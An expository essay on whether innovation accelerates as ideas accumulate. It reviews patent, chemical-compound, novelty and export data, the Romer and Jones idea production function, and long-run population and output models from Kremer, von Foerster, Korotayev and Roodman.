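Counts of patented technologies provide a better test of whether innovation speeds up as its ingredients accumulate. In *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (2014), Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues examined US patents from 1790 to 2010. They treated each of the patent examiners' roughly 161,000 technology codes as a technology, and each set of codes on a patent as a combination. One code, for example, covers the use of high-temperature superconductors in measuring and testing. If one patent carries codes A and B, and a later one carries A, B and C, the later patent adds one technology and one combination.

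Patents that combine technologies have become more common. Nearly half of nineteenth-century patents had a single technology code, compared with about 12 per cent at the end of the period. Over the whole period, 77 per cent had at least two.

For the first 80 years, the total numbers of patents, codes and combinations all grew exponentially. Some of this growth came from inventors hurrying to patent things that already existed, because the patent system was new. After about 1870 the growth of codes slowed sharply. About 150,000 codes had appeared by the late nineteenth century, and the next hundred years or more added only about 11,000. Patents and combinations kept growing together, with about 0.6 new combinations for every new patent throughout the two centuries.

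None of these three series shows the sustained acceleration that the TAP equation predicts. The number of ingredients grew more slowly than exponentially after 1870. The number of patents grew at most roughly exponentially over the long run, but unevenly. More than half of all the patents date from after 1980, following a long period in which American inventors received about the same number each year. Bellina and colleagues accept that US patents show no singularity, and note that earlier users of the TAP equation had to add ageing to explain this. Their own version fits the data without ageing, but it measures time by the number of codes, so the fit doesn't show how patenting changes from year to year.

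There is no sign of a diversity threshold either. The clearest break, around 1870, is a slowdown in new technologies and not a take-off.

The slowdown may be partly an artefact of the way the patent office classifies inventions. When examiners create a code, they also apply it to older patents, so a technology is dated from the earliest patent that fits its description. If the list of codes has a fixed length, the codes will tend to be matched early when there are many early patents, and there were already hundreds of thousands by 1890. An examiner can also file a radically new device under an old code. The data are better evidence that inventors can keep finding combinations of familiar elements than that they have stopped creating new elements.

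The patent counts are also evidence against the assumption that people combine things at random. When there were 10,000 codes, inventors had used about 10,000 of roughly a million possible combinations, so a random choice would have repeated an old one about 1 per cent of the time. About 40 per cent of patents reuse an existing combination. A few codes and combinations appear very often, and most appear rarely. Inventors search near what has already worked, as we would expect from Jones's argument about chicken ice cream.

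Older codes have not accumulated noticeably more uses than newer ones, although they have had longer to do so. This suggests that inventors use a technology less as it ages, which is the effect Solé and colleagues rely on to prevent a blow-up. But the counts don't show whether use falls slowly enough to still allow a blow-up.

### Are fresh combinations running out?

Inventors are in no danger of running out of possible combinations. Youn and colleagues found that the gap between possible and actual combinations widened over time because each patent used more codes, even though the number of codes had almost stopped growing. 150,000 codes can form about 11 billion pairs and about 560 trillion sets of three.

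The steady rate of 0.6 new combinations per patent may conceal a decline in exploration. A set of five codes is much more likely to be new than a set of two, because there are so many more possible sets of five. As the average number of codes per patent rose, the share of new combinations should have risen too if inventors were searching in the same way. It stayed constant, which suggests that they were choosing combinations closer to those already in use.

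The range of technologies that patents combine supports the same conclusion for recent decades. Youn and colleagues call a patent narrow if all its codes come from the same broad class of technology. About half of patents with several codes were narrow before 1930. The share fell to about 30 per cent in the decades after the Second World War, then rose from around 1970 back to about half. However, a patent can be important even if most of its codes come from one class. The patent for recombinant DNA, which made genetic engineering possible, had 24 codes, 20 of them from one class.

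The economist Matt Clancy looked for both renewal and depletion in *Inventing by Combining Pre-Existing Technologies* (2018), which also uses US patents. He found evidence that when a combination of technologies succeeds, inventors learn which similar ones are likely to work, and that they gradually use up the good ones. Invention in a field then speeds up if learning opens up opportunities faster than inventors exhaust them. Neither effect implies a particular number of technologies at which growth takes off.

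### Two centuries of new chemical compounds

Chemistry is particularly well suited to testing combinatorial models because chemists make new substances by combining old ones, and can then use the new substances to make others. *Exploration of the Chemical Space and Its Three Historical Regimes* (Llanos et al., 2019) used Reaxys, a database of published reactions and compounds, to count the new compounds reported each year from 1800 to 2015.

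The yearly number of new compounds grew exponentially at about 4.4 per cent a year, doubling about every 16 years and increasing roughly ten-thousandfold over the whole period. Output fell sharply during the world wars but returned to its old trend. Llanos and colleagues distinguish three periods, with breaks around 1860 and 1980, mainly because output became steadier from year to year. The theory of molecular structure arrived around the first break and gave chemists a much better guide to what they could make, but it did not permanently raise the growth rate.

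The number of known compounds increased about ten-thousandfold, but its growth rate hardly changed. This is strong evidence against the simplest combinatorial model, in which a fixed share of all pairs of compounds yields a new one each year. Under that model, the growth rate would rise in proportion to the number of compounds, so it should also have increased about ten-thousandfold. Chemistry looks supercritical, but its growth is not superexponential. If chemistry has a diversity threshold, it had already crossed it by 1800.

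The way chemists choose their ingredients may help explain the steady rate. Llanos and colleagues found that chemists strongly prefer certain starting materials and use them repeatedly. If chemists try each new compound with the same small set of familiar reagents, the number of reactions they try rises in proportion to the number of compounds, which gives exponential growth. But the number of chemists has also grown enormously, so the steady rate is weaker evidence of self-reinforcing innovation than it would be if that number had stayed constant.

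### The slowing rate of novelties

Tria and colleagues (2014), in *The Dynamics of Correlated Novelties*, tested the idea of the adjacent possible on records of words in books, edits to Wikipedia pages, songs people played on the music site Last.fm, and labels people attached to web pages. In each case they examined how the number of different items grew with the total number of events.

The number of different items grew more slowly than the number of events, as a power below 1. If the power is 0.5, for instance, a hundred times as many plays include only ten times as many different songs. New items keep appearing, but they make up a shrinking share of what people do.

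Tria and colleagues explain this with an urn of coloured balls. Someone draws a ball and returns it with several copies, so familiar colours become more common. When they draw a colour for the first time, they also add balls of several colours new to the urn. Each novelty thus makes others possible, as in Kauffman's theory. The rate of novelty still falls if the copies outnumber the new colours, but if the new colours outnumber the copies, the number of colours drawn so far grows in proportion to the number of draws. The model therefore has a parameter threshold, but growth per draw doesn't accelerate even above it.

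In calendar time, the growth in novelties depends on how fast activity grows. With a power of 0.5, activity that grows by 4 per cent a year produces growth in novelties of about 2 per cent a year. This growth is exponential, but it is driven by the growth in activity. Kauffman likes the model but objects that its colours never combine with one another, whereas goods do in the TAP equation. The data are also not a close measure of invention, because a song that a listener plays for the first time may be decades old.

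### Capabilities and exports

Export data best support the idea that variety makes further variety easier, though they compare countries rather than follow the world economy over centuries. Hausmann and Hidalgo (2011), in *The Network Structure of Economic Output*, found that countries with many kinds of exports tend to sell things that few other countries make. They explain this by supposing that each product requires a particular set of capabilities, such as skills, laws and infrastructure, which a country can't simply import.

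Suppose there are 100 capabilities and each product needs any given one with a probability of 10 per cent. If a country has 50 of them, there is a 5 per cent chance that a product needs a randomly chosen capability and the country lacks it. The country can therefore make about 0.95^100, or 0.6 per cent, of all products. With 60 capabilities it can make 1.7 per cent, with 80 it can make 13 per cent, and with 90 it can make 37 per cent. Ten more capabilities add about 1 percentage point for a country that has 50 and about 23 points for a country that has 80.

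Countries with few capabilities therefore gain little from acquiring one more. This resembles Kauffman's picture of economies stuck below a threshold, but the model has no threshold, because each additional capability raises the number of possible products by about 11 per cent whether the country has 50 capabilities or 90. The number of possible products thus grows exponentially with the number of capabilities. How it grows over time depends on how quickly countries acquire capabilities, which the model does not specify.

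In *Empirical Confirmation of Creative Destruction from World Trade Data*, Klimek, Hausmann and Thurner (2012) tracked yearly changes in countries' exports. Products tended to appear in bursts, and large numbers of older products disappeared in the years that followed. They did not find the reverse order, in which disappearances make room for new products. The products that disappeared tended to be less complex than the ones that replaced them.

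These findings support the cascades in the models that Thurner built with Hanel and Kauffman, and a model of the same family can reproduce the growth of a country's range of exports. But the findings don't provide an estimate of the critical number of goods. Trade statistics also sort exports into a fixed list of categories, so a product that first appears in a country's data is usually new to that country and not to the world. A country that starts to export televisions may be catching up with others by copying them, and its range of exports can grow quickly for a while even if invention worldwide is slowing down.

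## How growth theory models the production of ideas

Testing whether past discoveries make new ones easier requires a model that includes both the amount of research and the stock of ideas. Growth theorists built such models to explain why output per person keeps rising in countries that already have plenty of machines.

### Why investment alone does not sustain growth

Suppose the number of workers is fixed, output equals the cube root of the capital stock, people invest 24 per cent of output, and 6 per cent of capital wears out each year. With 1 unit of capital, output is 1, so people add 0.24 units and lose 0.06. With 8 units, output is only 2. Investment is then 0.48, just enough to replace what wears out, and growth stops. If people doubled their investment rate to 48 per cent, output would rise to 2.83 and then stop growing again.

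Growth stops because returns to capital diminish: each extra machine adds less output than the one before but costs as much to replace. As Solow explained in his Nobel lecture, a country that permanently invests more grows faster for a while and ends up richer, but its long-run growth rate stays the same. In his model, output per worker can keep growing only if technology keeps improving, for reasons the model doesn't explain. Solow later wrote that nobody had meant to deny that research contributes to progress, but that assuming a simple link between research spending and productivity would have seemed rash at the time.

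In the 1980s some theorists dropped the assumption of diminishing returns to capital. They counted skills and knowledge as kinds of capital and assumed that output was proportional to the total, so a higher investment rate would raise growth forever. *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (Jones 1995) checked this against data from rich countries. When a country permanently raised its investment rate by 1 percentage point, output per person ended up about 1 per cent higher, and the effect on growth disappeared within eight to ten years. This result fits models with diminishing returns much better than it fits the models that dropped them.

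### Romer's two models

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow suggested that firms learn by investing, and that other firms pick up what they learn. But returns to capital still diminished in his model, so growth stopped if the labour force stopped growing. *Increasing Returns and Long-Run Growth* (Romer, 1986) treated knowledge as a kind of capital whose returns increase. Each firm invests in knowledge for its own profit, but other firms can use some of that knowledge to become more productive. Growth can then speed up even with a constant population.

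Growth in Romer's model can't speed up without limit, because he also assumed diminishing returns in research. Suppose that knowledge grows by 5 per cent × x/(1 + x) a year, where x is research spending relative to the existing stock of knowledge. If x is 1, knowledge grows by 2.5 per cent, and if x is 9, by 4.5 per cent. As output grows faster than knowledge, the economy can afford a higher x, so the growth rate of knowledge rises towards 5 per cent but never reaches it. Increasing returns in making goods can therefore produce a long acceleration without output becoming infinite in a finite time.

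Romer soon abandoned this theory's assumption that firms accumulate knowledge in fixed proportion to their machines, which he had made to keep the mathematics simple. In a paper for the Brookings Institution, Romer (1990) concluded that long-run productivity growth must depend on something that does not rise one for one with investment in machines.

Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990) models technology as a stock of designs that paid researchers add to. If the disk-drive maker in his example sold each drive for what it costs to make one more, its revenue would pay for the factory and the workers but not for the 10,000 hours of design work. Romer therefore gives each inventor a patent and lets the patent's owner charge a monopoly price.

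A patent lets the inventor of a widget stop others from making it, but they can still study the patent and use what they learn to invent something else. All researchers can therefore draw on the whole stock of knowledge. Romer assumes that a researcher's yearly output of designs is proportional to that stock, so an engineer today invents more than an equally educated engineer did a century ago.

The model also has a threshold. A country with too little human capital, meaning education and training, may do no research and not grow at all. This resembles Kauffman's subcritical economy, except that the country lacks skills rather than a variety of goods.

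### The idea production function

Romer's equation for new designs is a special case of what economists call the idea production function:

dA/dt = θ·S^λ·A^φ

A is the stock of ideas, S is the amount of research, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much the flow of new ideas rises when more research is done at one time. It is below 1 if researchers get in one another's way or make the same discovery twice. If λ is 0.75, doubling the number of researchers raises the flow of new ideas by 68 per cent. The exponent φ measures how existing ideas affect the discovery of new ones. Past discoveries give researchers better tools, such as calculus and the microscope, which raises φ, but researchers also tend to make the easiest discoveries first, which lowers it. Romer set both exponents to 1.

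Dividing by A gives the growth rate of the stock, with β again standing for 1 − φ:

growth rate of A = θ·S^λ / A^β

The table starts with A = 1 and 2 per cent growth and keeps the number of researchers constant. The last column instead shows how the number of researchers would have to change to keep growth at 2 per cent when the stock doubles, if λ = 1.

| φ | Stock after 100 years | Growth rate in year 100 | Researchers needed when the stock doubles |
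|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 12.9 | 3.3% | 0.87 times as many |
| 1 | 7.4 | 2% | the same number |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1% | 1.41 times as many |
| 0 | 3 | 0.67% | twice as many |
| −1 | 2.2 | 0.4% | 4 times as many |

When φ is above 1, growth accelerates even if the number of researchers is fixed. With φ = 1.2, the stock of ideas becomes infinite after 250 years, or after 125 if there are twice as many researchers. When φ is exactly 1, growth is steady, and doubling the number of researchers permanently raises the growth rate from 2 to 4 per cent.

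When φ is between 0 and 1, existing ideas help researchers, but not enough to sustain a constant percentage growth rate without more researchers. Doubling the number of researchers at φ = 0.5 also raises growth to 4 per cent at first. But as the stock of ideas grows faster, further percentage gains become harder, and growth falls back towards the rate it would have had without the doubling. The stock eventually becomes about four times as large as it would otherwise have been. At φ = 0, the help from past ideas and the growing difficulty of finding new ones cancel out, so a fixed number of researchers finds the same number of ideas every year. Below 0, past discoveries on balance make new ones harder to find. At φ = −1, the number found each year halves each time the stock doubles.

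The phrase "increasing returns" is especially confusing here. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, uses a version of the model where λ is 1 and applies the phrase to research whenever φ is above 0. With φ = 0.5, doubling both the number of researchers and the stock of ideas raises the flow of new ideas 2.8-fold. But growth still slows if the number of researchers stays the same, because returns to the stock alone are diminishing.

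Returns in producing goods do not depend on φ. If output is the number of ideas times the number of workers, doubling both quadruples output, even when φ is −1 and doubling the stock of ideas has halved the yearly flow of new ones.

The value of φ also depends on how we measure ideas. Suppose that researchers add the same number of designs every year, so that φ is 0 for designs, and that productivity is the square of the number of designs. The yearly gain in productivity is then proportional to the square root of productivity, so φ is 0.5 for productivity. Changing the measure in this way never moves φ across 1, because if designs grow at a steady percentage rate, so does productivity. But two estimates of φ below 1 can differ because one counts designs and the other measures productivity.

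### When research effort grows

In reality the number of researchers has not been constant. Suppose it grows at a steady rate n, so that S^λ grows at λn. The growth rate of ideas, θ·S^λ/A^β, can be constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. The bottom grows at β times the growth rate of A, so λn = β × growth rate of A. The long-run growth rate is therefore

growth rate of A = λn/(1 − φ)

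If λ = 1 and research effort grows by 1 per cent a year, ideas grow by 2 per cent a year when φ = 0.5 and by 0.5 per cent when φ = −1. As long as φ is below 1, growth moves towards the rate set by these values. When ideas grow faster than that, the difficulty of finding new ones rises faster than research effort, so growth slows down. When they grow more slowly, the reverse happens and growth speeds up.

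Economists call these models semi-endogenous because researchers inside the economy produce the growth, but its long-run rate depends on how fast research effort grows, which usually depends on population growth. The ratio λ/β, which multiplies n in the formula, is the returns to research, r.

When research effort stops growing, economic growth slows gradually. With φ = 0.5, a growth rate of 2 per cent would take a century to fall to 1 per cent. If the number of researchers instead fell by 1 per cent a year, the stock of ideas would never exceed four times its starting level. In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), Jones finds that a declining population leads to stagnant living standards in standard models.

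### Jones's objection to Romer

Romer's choice of φ = 1 makes the growth rate proportional to the number of researchers. Jones calls this a strong scale effect, because a larger economy grows faster, and growth accelerates as the number of researchers rises. Romer held the number of researchers constant to get steady growth.

In *Time Series Tests*, Jones pointed out that the number of scientists and engineers in research and development had grown. In the United States it rose from fewer than 200,000 in 1950 to almost a million by the late 1980s, and in Japan from about 120,000 in 1965 to over 400,000 in 1987. If φ and λ were both 1, American growth should have risen roughly fivefold, from about 2 per cent a year to 10. But productivity growth showed no clear trend in the United States or Germany, and it fell in France and Japan.

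American growth had been steady for much longer than that. Jones shows that a trend line fitted to output per person from 1880 to 1929 and extended to 1987 gives a forecast only about 5 per cent too high. Growth averaged 1.81 per cent before 1929 and 1.75 per cent afterwards. Yearly growth fluctuates so much that Jones could not exclude a rise of 1.88 percentage points between 1880–1929 and 1950–1987, which would have doubled the growth rate. But even that rise is far smaller than the acceleration Romer's equation predicts.

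Countries use one another's ideas, so we might count researchers in all the leading economies together, but this makes the problem worse. Jones reports in *Growth and Ideas* that research employment in the United States, Japan, Germany, France and Britain combined rose more than eightfold between 1950 and 1993.

Jones's solution, in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), was to keep Romer's inventors and patents but let φ be less than 1. Growth can then stay steady as rising research effort offsets the increasing difficulty of discovery. Research subsidies no longer have a permanent effect on growth. They raise the level of income, perhaps greatly, but growth eventually returns to λn/(1 − φ). Jones thinks this may be needed to fit the data, since nothing in the previous century of American history seemed to have changed the growth rate permanently.

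The modified model still has a weak scale effect, meaning that a larger population eventually has more ideas and is therefore richer. Countries import ideas and differ in education and institutions, so the fact that China and India are populous but not among the richest countries doesn't refute this. Among studies that try to allow for such differences, Jones prefers one in which a 10 per cent larger workforce goes with 2 per cent higher output per worker. In another, the figure was 0.5 per cent, with a margin of error that includes zero. Comparisons between countries can't settle whether the effect exists, because if ideas spread everywhere at once, small countries would be as rich as large ones even if the world as a whole gained from having more researchers.

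### Spreading research over more products

Other economists accepted Jones's evidence but wanted a model in which research policy could still have a lasting effect on growth. Young, in *Growth without Scale Effects* (1998), and several others argued that a larger economy also develops a greater variety of products, so each product gets no more research than before. Suppose an economy has 1,000 researchers working on 10 products, and its population doubles. If it now has 2,000 researchers working on 20 products, each product still has 100 researchers and improves at the same rate as before, even with φ = 1. If the government instead persuades a larger share of the workforce to do research, every product gets more researchers, and growth rises permanently.

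Jones objects that the theory requires the number of products to grow exactly in proportion to population. If the number of products grows as population to the power b, then b must equal 1. If b is 0.9, each doubling of the population leaves 7 per cent more researchers per product, and growth keeps rising. If b is 1.1, each doubling leaves 7 per cent fewer, and the improvement of existing products eventually fades out. The theory also needs φ = 1, so it depends on two exact values, whereas Romer's depends on one.

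This objection matters less over a few decades than over the very long run. At b = 0.9, a fivefold increase in population and researchers would raise research per product by only 17 per cent, and growth from 2 to about 2.3 per cent, which would be hard to see in the data. The claim that research policy can raise growth forever would be much harder to defend, because it depends on what happens after many doublings.

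If φ is above 1 and products multiply faster than people, growth can explode or die down, depending on its initial rate. With φ at 1.5 and research per product shrinking by 1 per cent a year, growth in each product accelerates towards a blow-up if it starts above 2 per cent a year and fades if it starts below that.

### The knife-edge

Steady growth with a fixed number of researchers requires φ to be exactly 1. Romer admitted that this made unbounded growth "more like an assumption than a result of the model". Solow made the same complaint about theories that require exactly constant returns to capital, and wrote that one would have to believe in the tooth fairy to expect such luck.

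Jones has also suggested that the difference between φ = 1 and φ = 0.95 should not matter much, and that the evidence doesn't necessarily rule out 0.95. He is right that the two are similar, since with a fixed number of researchers and φ = 0.95, growth that starts at 2 per cent would take 1,000 years to halve. But because they are similar, the evidence against φ = 1 also counts against 0.95. With λ = 1, a fivefold rise in research effort between 1950 and 1988 would have raised growth from 2 per cent to about 9, compared with 10 if φ were 1. A value as high as 0.95 is plausible only if λ is very small or something else held growth back.

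Semi-endogenous models can produce steady growth for any φ below 1, but only if research effort grows exponentially. If population growth drives research effort, births minus deaths must stay proportional to population, which means an exponent of exactly 1. This is easier to believe than φ = 1, because twice as many people tend to have twice as many children. But this proportionality is not a law, and birth rates in rich countries have fallen too low to maintain their populations.

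A φ above 1 raises a different difficulty because it makes knowledge infinite at a definite date, so Hakenes and Irmen excluded such values. Romer assumed diminishing returns in research in his 1986 model partly for a more technical reason. People in the model choose the plan that gives them the most well-being over all future time. If consumption can grow too fast, total well-being may be infinite, and there may be no best plan.

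If an equation is meant to describe growth forever, and a value of φ makes it predict something impossible, then the equation with that value is false. Theorists who study the very long run therefore have good reason to look for another.

But as Sandberg objected, an equation can describe growth well for a time and then stop applying. For instance, φ could be 1.2 today and fall below 1 once the easier discoveries have been made.

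Rejecting every exponent that eventually leads to a physical impossibility might also rule out φ = 1, which the theorists meant to keep. Sandberg notes that even with space travel, the volume that people can reach grows at most as the cube of time, so no growth that depends on physical resources can remain exponential. Romer defended φ = 1 on the ground that assumptions about the far future, when the stock of ideas is much larger, hardly affect the questions he wanted to answer. Anyone who accepts that defence should also accept it for φ = 1.2.

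The growth record is a much better reason to doubt that φ has been above 1, because it relies on what happened rather than on what theorists find plausible. Jones's *The Facts of Economic Growth* puts average American growth at 2.03 per cent a year from 1870 to 2007, and at 1.82 per cent from 1973 to 1995. With φ = 1.2 and a constant number of researchers, growth of 2 per cent should have risen to 3.3 per cent within a century. The number of researchers was increasing rapidly, so growth should have risen even more. This argument could fail if something else was slowing growth down.

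A φ below 1 doesn't rule out a blow-up either. Sandberg describes a model in which research also uses capital, such as laboratories and computers. Better technology raises output, and people invest part of that output in more research capital. With a fixed population, the model can reach infinity in finite time if φ plus the exponent on research capital is more than 1. For example, if φ is 0.6 and the exponent on capital is 0.5, their sum is 1.1, so growth can explode even though neither exponent is high enough alone. The exponent on capital is likely to be larger when machines can do more of the research.

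## What long-run data on population and output show

Better technology can add to research by supplying machines. For most of history it also increased the population, because improved tools and crops let the land feed more people, and more people found more ideas. This loop can make growth accelerate even if φ is well below 1. Several researchers have looked for it in estimates of world population and output, some of which go back a million years.

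### More people, more ideas, more people

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) combines two older ideas. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population grows until people are too poor for it to grow further. Simon Kuznets argued in 1960 that a larger population has more potential inventors. Because ideas are non-rival, everyone can use what any inventor discovers.

Let L be population and A the level of technology. The amount of land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less than the one before. Kremer suggests one-third as a generous estimate of land's share of output, which gives

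output = A·L^(2/3), and income per person = A/L^(1/3)

If population always adjusts to keep income at subsistence, L^(1/3) must rise in step with A, so population grows three times as fast as technology. Suppose also that each person is equally likely to invent something however many other people there are. Technology then grows at a rate g·L, where g measures how inventive the average person is, and

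growth rate of L = 3g·L

Each doubling of population doubles its growth rate. This pattern fits the simple growth equation with an exponent of 2, in which population becomes infinite at a finite date.

This version sets both φ and λ to 1. If we put population into the general idea production function instead, the population growth rate is proportional to L^(λ − β/3), so it rises with population whenever r = λ/β is above one-third. The threshold is low because every 1 per cent improvement in technology adds 3 per cent to the number of inventors. With λ = 1 and φ = 0, doubling the population raises its growth rate by 59 per cent, and acceleration stops only if φ is −2 or lower. Accelerating population growth in the past is therefore no evidence that φ exceeds 1, or that a fixed number of researchers could make progress accelerate.

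Kremer rules out a φ above 1 because growth in income per person rose from about 0.5 to 2 per cent a year during the nineteenth century but did not rise by even more in the twentieth. He also calculates values that would fit both periods. If technology grows by 2 per cent a year and population by 1 per cent, r is 2, and the historical pattern then implies a φ of 0.4 and a λ of 1.2. But the number of researchers grew much faster than population in the twentieth century, so this r is probably too high.

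### A million years of estimates

Kremer tested the prediction on estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990. The table shows some of these estimates, each with the average growth rate from that date to the next one in his data. The last column is that rate divided by the population in billions, which should be constant if the simple model is right.

| Date | Population (millions) | Growth per year | Growth per billion people |
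|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 BC | 1 | 0.0004% | 0.4 |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% | 1.1 |
| 4000 BC | 7 | 0.069% | 9.9 |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.14% | 2.8 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% | 0.3 |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.6 |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | 0.6 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.5 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 0.7 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 0.4 |

Across all 37 periods, each extra billion people was associated with population growth about 0.52 percentage points higher, and population accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in growth rates. Giving longer periods more weight lowered that share to 62 per cent. Estimates of the exponent on population ranged from 0.9 to 1.4, close to the simple model's prediction of 1. Three other sets of population estimates gave similar results, as did separate figures for Europe, China and India.

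The early data have little effect on this fit. For 4000 BC, the fitted line predicts growth of about 0.0014 per cent a year, roughly a fiftieth of the estimated rate. But the error is only 0.07 percentage points, which hardly matters in a regression that also includes the 2 per cent growth of the 1960s. Kremer defends this by arguing that early growth was certainly tiny, so mistakes in measuring it must be tiny too. That is true, but it also means the regression mainly tests the model on the past few centuries.

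### Societies cut off by rising seas

At the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC, melting ice flooded the land bridges between several regions of the world. People in the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and nearby Flinders Island then had almost no contact with the Old World or one another until after 1492. If all these regions started with similar technology and population densities, the larger ones had more inventors and should have advanced faster.

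| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018 to 0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0068 | 0 |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers with boomerangs and spear-throwers. Tasmanians had neither tool and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last people on Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculates that if size made no difference, the chance of the five regions falling in this order would be 1 in 120.

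This is better evidence than the regression, because a trend that affected the whole world equally could not produce it. But there are only five cases, and large regions also have more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which could also explain their higher densities. The simple model also matches the densities poorly. To reach the Old World's density by 1500, the growth rate has to rise by 3.35 percentage points per billion people, over six times the regression estimate. The model then predicts only 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas in 1500, and an infinite population in the Old World about 73 years after that.

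### Growth in the leading economies

Romer's 1986 paper modelled how increasing returns to knowledge could make growth speed up, and also offered historical evidence. Output per hour worked hardly grew in the Netherlands, the leading economy for most of the eighteenth century. In Britain, the next leader, it grew by about 0.5 per cent a year from 1785 to 1820 and by 1.4 per cent from 1820 to 1890. In the United States it grew by 2.3 per cent a year from 1890 to 1979.

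A country that overtakes the leader has usually grown faster than it, so growth rates tend to look higher after each change of leader. This can't explain the rise in growth rates within Britain, so the acceleration was probably real, but it seems to have ended around 1900. American growth was about the same after 1929 as before in the data Jones used against Romer's later model.

### Infinity on 13 November 2026

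In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population over the previous two thousand years:

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a curve to historical population estimates on which population roughly doubles whenever the time left until late 2026 halves. They announced that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, which Kremer (1993) presumes was a joke. They had no economic model, but their curve is almost exactly the one that Kremer's model later produced.

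| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | about 6 |
| November 2026 | infinite | about 8.3 |

The figure for 2026 comes from TVOvermind's *Physicist Predicted In 1960 That Humanity Would Overwhelm Earth By 2026*. The formula's population predictions were too low for more than thirty years. Population was still above the predicted level in 1994, according to Willms in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*. But the percentage growth rate had been falling since about 1970, while the formula required it to keep rising. Comparing only population totals would not have revealed this change for over twenty years.

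### Why richer families ended the acceleration

Kremer's fuller model explains why the acceleration had to end. If land's share is one-third, technology that improves by 1 per cent a year raises income per person unless population grows by at least 3 per cent, which is close to the fastest that large populations have ever grown. Once technology improves faster than 1 per cent a year, people get richer. In poor societies, more income means that more children survive. In richer ones, parents have fewer children, partly because higher wages make their time more valuable and partly because they spend more on educating each child. Demographers call this shift to smaller families, which follows a fall in death rates, the demographic transition.

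The world's birth rate is now slightly under half its 1960 level, as IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) reports. The United Nations expects population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084, according to Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026).

Kremer took the fall in births from existing evidence, so the fuller model did not predict it. But the model does show that the feedback between population and ideas broke because new ideas stopped leading to population growth. A larger population may still find more ideas.

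Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, dates the break to about 1880 and uses it to explain why income per person in the leading economies has since grown steadily at about 2 per cent a year. But world population growth kept accelerating until the 1960s, and ideas cross borders, so the 1880 date holds only if most of the additional people contributed little to frontier research. That is plausible because most of them lived in poor countries at the time.

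### Explaining 99 per cent of the variation

In *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth*, Korotayev and Malkov (2012) say that a very simple model with the same assumptions as Kremer's accounts for more than 99 per cent of the variation in world population and output between AD 1 and 1973. They find that population follows a curve of the form C/(t* − t), where C is a constant and t* is the date at which the curve reaches infinity, and that output follows C/(t* − t)². Their best fit for output puts that date at 23 July 2005. The output curve has a squared term because output is population multiplied by income per person, and both were rising.

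The 99 per cent figure is much less impressive than it sounds. The two also tried each curve on the other series, and all four fits accounted for more than 99.5 per cent of the variation:

| Series and curve | Variation explained | Becomes infinite in |
|---|---|---|
| Population, C/(t* − t) | 99.91% | 2014 |
| Population, C/(t* − t)² | 99.63% | 2065 |
| Output, C/(t* − t)² | 99.86% | 2006 |
| Output, C/(t* − t) | 99.56% | 1987 |

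We therefore can't use a fit this close to determine whether population becomes infinite in 2014 or 2065. The share of variation explained depends on absolute amounts, so the large values of the twentieth century dominate it. The preferred output curve explains 99.86 per cent of the variation, but its value for AD 1 is too low by a factor of about 18. It gives about $4 billion, while the usual estimates of $467 a head and 170 million people give $79 billion.

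Korotayev and Malkov have a better answer to the objection that humanity was not one society before 1492. Most people already lived in a belt of connected societies from the Atlantic to the Pacific, and iron-working spread across it within a few centuries. Tasmania was isolated, but its population of a few thousand was too small to affect the world total.

### A model with random shocks

The curves so far treat history as a smooth path with errors scattered around it. But a plague that delays an invention also delays everything that would have followed from it. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, therefore built the shocks into the process. Informally,

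growth rate of output = s·Y^B + δ + random shock

Y is world output, s measures how much of it people reinvest and how productively, and δ is a small constant for wear and decay. B is the scale effect, and if it is above zero, a larger economy grows faster.

From estimates for 10,000 BC to 2019, Roodman gets a B of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 per cent. In the fitted model, an eventual explosion is practically certain, with a median date of 2047. The median date stays between 2043 and 2050 when he makes the oldest figures up to 2.7 times larger or smaller and changes later ones by progressively less.

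The choice of data series and starting date matters more. The same model, fitted to population alone, gives a median explosion date of 2175. Fitted to output per person, it performs so badly that half of its simulated histories explode by 6600 BC. If the output data start a million years ago, the model gives early humans a 98 per cent chance of never taking off, but that outcome becomes almost impossible if the data start in 10,000 BC.

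The model also fits recent decades poorly. Growth was faster than it predicts during the nineteenth century, but has fallen increasingly short of its predictions since 1960. By the formula for blow-up times, a smooth curve with this scale effect and an explosion in 2047 requires growth of about 6.5 per cent in 2019. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, or grew about 3.7 per cent a year. When Roodman used data only up to 2000, the median predicted date of the explosion was 2031, so adding 19 years of data moved it back by 16 years. He reposted the paper in May 2026, but its data still end in 2019.

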